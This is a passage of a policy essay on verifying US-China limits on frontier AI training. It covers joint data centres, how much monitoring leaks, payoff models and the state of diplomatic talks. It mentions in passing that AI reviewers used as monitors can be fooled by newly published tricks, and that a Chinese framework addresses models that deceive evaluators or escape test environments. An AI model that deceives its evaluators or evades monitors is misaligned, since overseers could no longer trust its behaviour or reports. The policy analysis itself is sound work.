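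The advantage of a wider body is that it could inspect sites in more countries. Daley notes that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Chinese organisations have rented advanced processors in overseas data centres, and TechRadar reports that the US Commerce Department has introduced restrictions on this. A body that includes the host country might have a right to inspect such sites, which two rivals acting alone would not automatically have.

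### A data centre that both build and guard

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which the states would install narrow-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres to show what happened at each site. The states would also create a mutually verified data centre that can analyse private records without revealing them. This joint centre would do the recomputation and run the AI reviewer.

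Both sides would have to trust the chips in the joint centre. They could buy more than they need and dismantle a random selection. This would probably expose a large batch of swapped chips, but it would do little against a hidden fault in every chip of one design. It might be safer to have each side supply a separate row of machines, and to release a verdict only when the results from both rows match. That would require twice the hardware and lead to more disputes about rounding.

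The centre would also need enough chips. Re-running one in every 10,000 records from a site with 100,000 H100s would occupy only ten H100s on average, but a segment of a large training run has to be re-run as a whole. A centre with 1,000 H100s would take about four days to repeat one hour of work by 100,000, even if it could reproduce the original calculation on fewer chips.

The centre's location may be the biggest obstacle to agreement. If it were in the United States, China would have to send its model weights there, where the American government could seize them. A centre in a neutral country would hold both states' secrets, and that country's spies could try to steal them. Two centres, one in each country, look better because a host that seized its local centre would get only its own secrets. However, the host would have more opportunities to tamper with the equipment, so the other side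 would need to keep guards there at all times.

Guards with the power to stop suspicious work can also use it to block honest work. Because the reference run on 100,000 chips must be caught within 29 days, an inspected state could avoid detection by arguing about procedure until time runs out. The treaty could set a deadline of a few days for a verdict and give inspectors the right to managed access if none is reached by then.

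| Arrangement | Chips each side must trust | Code and model each side must trust | If verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side runs its own verifier | Its own, plus the optical links and the sealed room | Its own | Recompute, or bring in a neutral machine or human inspectors |
| One open model | Its own | The shared model, which both have examined | Look for faulty or altered hardware |
| Neutral body | The body's | The body's | There is one verdict, so the only remedy is an appeal |
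| Joint data centre | Those in the centre, or its own row | Software and a model that both approve | Repeat the work with both teams watching |

For the reference rule, the option in the first row seems the easiest for both governments to accept because it requires the least trust. Its weakness is that the governments could disagree on questions of judgement, though the shared open model would reduce such disagreement. A small joint centre could then handle only the disputed cases, so fewer secrets would enter it.

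### Better detection and better spying

Daley's main objection applies to all four arrangements. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal other information from the same data. Besides learning the timing of experiments, a rival could use records of chip failures to learn how reliable a country's computing base is. The rival can also store the data, so the inspected state has to consider what future AI systems will be able to infer from it.

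Daley describes a loop in which a state restricts its data because it fears what could be inferred from it, and the restrictions leave its rival less certain of compliance. Better AI restores some of that certainty but makes the inferences harder to limit. The inspected state then assumes the worst about any access it grants, while its rival asks for more. A technically stronger monitor can therefore make agreement less likely. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security has the same structure, and Daley adds that progress in AI can worsen both sides of it.

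Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Cooperative monitoring should keep the compliance signal separate from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Technical experts would have to test how much information leaks over many queries, and how much more a rival could learn by combining the answers with other sources. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that a whole treaty regime could withstand a hostile state.

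One reply extends Rowstron's method of counting possible answers to a rival that also has other information. Let X be the inspected party's secret, E everything the rival already knows, and V the verdict. Information theory gives

I(X; V | E) ≤ log₂(number of possible verdicts)

The left side is the information about X, in bits, that the verdict adds to E. The limit holds whatever E contains, including satellite images, hiring records and power data, and whatever AI system the rival uses. If a site reports "compliant" or "not compliant" once a week, a year of reports adds at most 52 bits, and only about 4 bits on average if the rival already expects "compliant" 99% of the time. Under this arrangement, a better AI inside the sealed room can improve detection without increasing what leaves the room, which would break Daley's loop.

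The reply has the same gaps as Rowstron's limit, because the timing of reports can leak information and a few bits can be valuable. It also assumes that the room is sealed, which nobody has tested against a state.

Dong similarly claims that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true of well-defined calculations, but Daley points out that such a proof cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

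A state might also argue, with some justification, that the inferences are not a drawback of signing a treaty, because its rival will study satellite images and job advertisements either way. Daley accepts that no cooperative safeguard can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. But the agreement would give those agencies a list of declared sites and chip counts to focus on, and that list is much longer than 52 bits.

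The objection is therefore strong against proposals that send telemetry or chip records to a rival, but much weaker against a sealed reviewer that releases one verdict a week. This is a good reason to prefer on-site analysis, even when it costs more.

Daley also expects opponents of an agreement to exploit technical doubt. During the nuclear test-ban debates, opponents of a ban emphasised cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs that would reveal the test. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater. AI reviewers are even more exposed to this tactic, because anyone can publish a new way to fool a language model within days.

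To limit this, Daley wants tests with threat models agreed beforehand, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A vetted panel would keep the evasion methods secret. He also wants joint testing to start before governments have fixed their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts worked this way for two decades on the monitoring system that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

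### What scholars in China and the United States propose

Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, agrees with Daley that cooperation should come before trust, though people often suggest the reverse. Dong's reason is that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. Scientists in China, the United States, Europe and Singapore should decide together which capabilities to test and how to check them without exposing weights or trade secrets.

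Dong also accuses Washington of using terms such as "frontier threshold" and "safety case" as tools of industrial policy to protect American firms and justify export controls. Dong accepts that verification will not remove politics, since states will still argue about red lines and the origin of test data. Because models change quickly and may behave differently under test, Dong wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

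Dong writes mostly about testing models before release and keeping reliable records of what they do afterwards. That is easier to accept than the reference rule because it involves only models the developer admits having. Testing those models does not show whether the developer has others.

A more direct sign of common ground is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve authors, including Chinese and Western researchers, that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. It treats approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will need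 further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and their colleagues urge the US government to speed up the development of verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They are unsure whether the benefits of deliberately slowing AI development would outweigh the costs, and present their measures as preparation in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Their seven policy areas also include diplomacy and extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power.

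The last aim is in tension with verification. A larger lead might persuade China to negotiate, as they hope, but it would also give the United States more to lose by being monitored. The Korea Times reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state television network, that talks on AI safety might turn into one more effort to hold back Chinese technology. Chinese readers could take this aim as support for that warning.

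According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in verification.

Others think binding, verifiable agreements are a long way off. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that the US and Chinese governments cannot yet get the necessary information from their own companies. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has broad powers over its companies but divides oversight among several ministries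 and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

Official US-China contacts on AI resumed in 2026 after a two-year gap. The two governments had met in Geneva in May 2024, following unofficial talks that Dong's centre and the Brookings Institution had held since 2019 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). Beijing announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not yet issued a matching statement.

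China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

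On 10 November Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid what The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes as fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November while officials were still settling the agenda.

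Neither government has listed verification of limits on AI development among the topics it has made public. An exchange of testing methods could help later by giving the two sides a common vocabulary and some shared test cases. The incident channel requires much less than verification would. Each government would need its own system for collecting reports from companies, and the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect this kind of notification rather than comprehensive governance. One of them, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September result may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

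The Shenzhen meeting shows how far the governments are from verification. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule would be hard to check anyway. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

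Chinese officials publicly favour dialogue but are wary of its purpose. In July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and he opposed stretching the idea of national security or placing one country's security above that of others. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the call for cooperation on 13 November and criticised the tendency to treat technology as a security matter. Three days later, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). None of these statements commits China to admitting inspectors or rules it out.

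Neither China nor the United States gives its own independent evaluators a legal right to the access that a treaty would give a rival. China's latest safety framework covers models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. But The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, explains that the framework is guidance and creates no enforceable right of continuing access to training. Chinese regulators do have the power to inspect training data and algorithms. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promoted placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, but this is still a proposal. Domestic rules granting such access would be a sensible first step, because companies would get used to being checked before foreigners took part.

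### Verification cannot create the wish for restraint

Daley states that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that both states value early warning of each other's training runs. The Glass Perimeter proposal similarly assumes two adversaries who both want a deal.

A simple calculation shows why the assumption matters. Let w be the chance that a rival would surprise a state with a powerful new model, and L the loss that a warning would prevent. Let s be the chance that the state could itself surprise the rival, and A the advantage it would lose if the rival had warning. If monitoring catches undeclared runs on both sides with probability d and costs the state c in leaked secrets, the value of signing is

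d(wL − sA) − c

Suppose two evenly matched states each have w = s = 0.3, L = 100, A = 60 and c = 5. With weak monitoring (d = 0.3), signing is worth −1.4 to each state, so they refuse. Strong monitoring (d = 0.9) raises that value to 5.8, so they sign.

Now suppose one state is well ahead, with w = 0.1 and s = 0.4. Signing is worth −9.2 to it with weak monitoring and −17.6 with strong monitoring. Stronger monitoring makes the leader less willing to sign because it protects the rival from a surprise move by the leader. Cheaper or more private monitoring would reduce c, but the leader would refuse even if c were zero. Daley expects the same of any state that counts on a lasting advantage.

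The evidence about the two governments is mixed. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their technological advantage. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Yet in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause as well. A verifier that both sides accept would remove an obstacle for a government that hesitates for that reason.
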